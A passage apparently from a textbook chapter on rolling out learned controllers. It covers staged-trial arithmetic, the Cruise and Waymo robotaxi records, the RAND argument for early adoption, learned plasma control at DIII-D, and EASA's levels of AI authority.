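The ten-month trial is a poor plan because expanding to 100 sites after one month prevents slightly more failures and gives up less than a fifth as much benefit. The first month at ten sites is still useful because it limits the damage from faults that show up almost immediately.

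Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. Compared with switching everywhere at once, the ten-month trial prevents 5.3 failures, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from each failure exceeds the benefit from about 1,900 site-months of use. For the plan in the third row, the threshold is about 330 site-months. If the network saves €10,000 per site per month, these thresholds are about €19 million and €3.3 million. An explosion could easily cost more than that, but a batch of impure product rarely would.

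A fast response reduces the risk of switching everywhere. At 1,000 sites, the first failure comes after about three days on average. If the company stops every controller D months after that, the expected number of failures is

1 + NλD

where N is the number of sites and λ is the failure rate per site-month. A delay of one day gives 1.3 failures at 1,000 sites, while a delay of 24 days gives 9. At ten sites, the longer delay still gives only 1.1. A company that can detect a failure at once, stop all its controllers and safely return to the old ones therefore has a much better case for moving quickly.

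All of these figures assume that failures at different sites are independent. If a cold spell or a software update triggers the fault, all 1,000 sites can fail on the same day, before anyone has time to react. This favours expanding in steps, preferably across different climates and seasons.

Very rare faults weaken the case for a small trial. If a fault appears once per 10,000 site-months, engineers following the plan in the third row have only a 1% chance of finding it before full scale. They have to look for these faults in other ways, such as proofs and searches in simulation, and prepare for the ones they miss.

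### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, quickly expanded a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. It won permission to charge for late-night rides on 2 June 2022, and the next day one of its cars, while turning left, collided with a Toyota. Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022) reports that 80 cars were running the software involved. Cruise said in its recall report that the car had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision, but also released an update that improved the software's predictions.

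By March 2023, 300 cars had the current software. That month, one of them hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had mispredicted the bus's movement. According to Cruise's April *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a release on 12 January had introduced the fault into every car, and an update removed it two days after the crash.

This episode partly supports using a large fleet. The fault took 70 days to show, and in that time 300 cars could have accumulated up to 21,000 car-days, which would have taken ten cars almost six years. The crash caused no more than a recall and a software update, so finding the fault this way did fairly little harm, but Cruise could not count on the next fault being as mild.

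San Francisco had asked state regulators to approve expansion in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023). In August 2023, a state commission approved further expansion. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. Hull (2023) reported for Bloomberg that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then made Cruise halve its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

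On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise car and threw her into its path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the Cruise car's first contact with her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 seconds | The pedestrian is about to cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
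| −2.9 seconds | The human driver hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the car's lane; braking now would still avoid contact |
| −0.25 seconds | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts pulling over and drags her about 20 feet |
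| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |

Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving again. It stopped early because it detected a problem with its own motion, and it had not registered that a woman was underneath. Had it not stopped early, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road until October 2023. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Cruise said in its November *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all 950 cars with the driverless software had the same fault. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

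By this estimate, the chance of a recurrence was between about 1% and 10% if the fleet drove a million miles in those 24 days. But Cruise completed the estimate only on the day it paused the fleet, so it had decided to keep driving without knowing how often the fault would occur.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in its *Consent Order* of September 2024 for this omission. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* that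 Cruise had ceased operations.

### What the Cruise case says about learned control

Learned control explains only part of the crash. Koopman attributes the car's acceleration towards the pedestrian to a machine-learned prediction that she would be out of the way in time. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after many kinds of collision, and it did so here because it misclassified this one. The published findings don't show whether a learned component made that classification. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the system worked largely as built but that its design did not cover this situation.

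Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response, much like handing control to a backup controller. It was dangerous here because the car's information about its surroundings was wrong.

A slower expansion probably would not have revealed the fault before the crash. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would need almost 14 years to cover even 10 million miles. Koopman's other criticisms are therefore more useful, because the measures they call for did not require Cruise to foresee this exact crash. He argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. He also recommends that a car wait for remote assistance before moving after a collision, and that a company stop its fleet after a major event.

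### Waymo's expansion up to 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, started more slowly than Cruise. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reviewed its first million miles without a human driver. Cruise had also passed a million driverless miles by the time of the bus crash that March, although its recall records for driverless software go back only to October 2021.

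Waymo later grew quickly. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*), and it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week by September 2026 (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). But it had more time than Cruise to learn from a small service before it expanded.

Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five cities up to June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. It puts the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 55, which implies that about 58 were expected and three occurred. With so few crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The airbag figure is based on far more crashes,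 about 78 observed against 435 expected.

These are the company's own comparisons, and the results depend on the benchmark. Infobae reports the objection that many human drivers have older cars without automatic emergency braking, so part of the difference may come from the equipment. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo drives only on roads it has mapped in advance. According to Infobae, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction in crashes, 68%. The institute's president also warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

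The record is weaker evidence about deaths. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test without any deaths, but the record includes at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. That crash may not reflect badly on Waymo's driving, but a comparison with human death rates would have to treat similar crashes involving human drivers in the same way.

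A good average safety record can hide faults that every car shares. Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the local school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses, and that Waymo refused. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

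Human backup needs testing too, because human error contributed to at least one violation. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Waymo's cars also shared a problem on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of trouble around construction sites. After the service resumed, its cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but its recall covered all 4,488 vehicles. California barred the cars from its freeways, as Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton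 Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) also reports. The cars could still drive on other streets, so the regulator withdrew permission only where the problem had appeared.

Two companies are too few to show that gradual expansion caused the better outcome. Waymo and Cruise had different cars, software, managers and routes. Waymo's crash figures also describe its whole system, including remote assistance and hand-written rules. The recalls show that starting slowly does not protect a company from later faults, and by the time Waymo encountered them, an error in its software could affect thousands of cars.

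### The case for speed

While engineers test automated cars, human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing automated cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of futures with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over the long term, waiting never saved a meaningful number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

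About 37,000 people were dying on American roads each year at the time. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, they would save about 3,700 lives a year. Even if they did only a tenth of it, a ten-year delay would lead to about 3,700 more deaths. The cars might also improve faster in use than in testing, because they would encounter more unusual situations.

Waymo's record gives the argument some support. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, each month of delay in deploying a fleet of that size would lead to about four more such crashes.

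The weak point in Kalra and Groves's argument is that it takes the safety level as given. Test drives can't establish within a reasonable time that a new car is 10% safer, because the difference in death rates is so small. If engineers estimate a 10% improvement but the cars are 20% more dangerous, early adoption causes extra deaths until someone notices. Allowing limited use early is a better response to this uncertainty than waiting for near-perfection, because it yields some benefit and some of the missing evidence.

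The RAND argument supports adopting self-driving cars early, but it doesn't require every car to switch at once. In the simulations, their share of driving grows over years. The argument applies best where the existing controller does serious harm. There is much less reason to hurry with a distillation column that already runs safely but uses more steam than necessary.

### Direct control at DIII-D

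At the American tokamak DIII-D, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) let learned controllers directly command the 18 magnetic coils that shape the plasma. They report that the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge without additional tuning. Each controller read the magnetic sensors and issued new commands every 250 microseconds, too fast for a person to approve.

The controllers had trained entirely in a simulator, which included the electronics that drive the coils. To account for differences between the simulator and the real machine, training varied the plasma's temperature, its impurities and the starting currents in the coils, and added noise to the measurements.

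The team also limited the damage a failure could do. The existing control system started each discharge, and a learned controller took over only near the end, when the other researchers had the data they needed and the plasma was already close to the target shape. In the first test, the controller ran for half a second while a separate, faster loop helped to keep the plasma's vertical position stable. In the next discharge, the team extended the period to three seconds and switched off the fast loop partway through. If a test had gone badly, the team would have lost the rest of one discharge on one machine. An experimental tokamak can usually withstand that, as TCV did when several of its optimised shutdowns ended in disruptions.

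In the three-second test, the controller reached its targets and the plasma's centre stayed where it should, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the reference case, and the controller's total coil current was 15% lower. Another controller, trained on a plasma with little extra heating, kept control under continuous strong heating, but its errors were larger until the heating stopped.

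Before the second session, Subbotin and colleagues changed how training treated the plasma's pressure. The new controllers mostly kept the plasma's centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target and were less sensitive to heating, but the point where the magnetic field lines cross at the plasma's edge was still typically off by about 4 centimetres vertically. "Without tuning" therefore means that no controller was adjusted on the machine, although the team did improve the training method between sessions.

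These tests are direct use in that the controllers had no shadow or advisory stage on the plasma. They otherwise resemble adoption in steps, because the first trial was short and a familiar controller ran the rest of the discharge. A power plant could not tolerate failures so easily. For such plants, Subbotin and colleagues propose setting a strict range of normal operation and treating anything outside it as a failure that triggers the machine's protection.

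### Approval before use and self-certification

Aviation authorities must approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels by how decisions are shared between the system and people. The right-hand column shows how these levels apply to the tank.

| Level | What the system does | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
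| 1A | Supplies information | Shows a forecast of the level |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends a command |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under a person's supervision | Holds the level while an operator monitors it |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Agrees with the operator who handles which valve |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Runs the tank with a manual override |
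| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Runs the tank without a manual override |

The levels describe a system's authority, so a well-tested system and a poorly tested one can have the same level. EASA is also issuing its guidance in steps, starting with Level 1 in 2021 and adding Level 2 in 2024. The 2024 edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore excludes a controller that learned by reinforcement and acts alone, because of both its training method and its level of authority.

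Developers also need a standard for producing acceptable evidence. Under conventional aviation software standards, engineers trace each part of a program to a requirement, but they cannot do this for individual weights in a network. In 2019, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International began work on a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its publication has been delayed several times, and it was still unpublished when EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI in late 2025. The first edition is meant for networks that are trained with supervised learning before installation and do not change in operation. Until a suitable standard exists, an applicant has to agree with the authority on what evidence is sufficient, which is slow and favours modest uses.

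American manufacturers certify for themselves that their road vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes and airbags but include no general driving test for automated cars. NHTSA steps in afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In its letter about the Cruise recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), NHTSA reminded the company that a manufacturer may not sell or deploy equipment with a defect it has reported until it has remedied that defect. In early 2026, Congress was considering a law to make it easier to deploy cars without human controls, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026).

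States can add their own conditions, so Cruise did need permits in California. The permits didn't prevent the expansion or the crash, but they let the state halve the fleet in August and suspend the service in October without first proving a defect. Approval in advance also has limits, since aviation authorities had certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

Eleven months after Cruise paused its driverless fleet, NHTSA's consent order required the company to report the benchmarks it had to meet to maintain or expand its operations, and those at which it would scale back. These are the kind of conditions an engineer would set for starting a trial.
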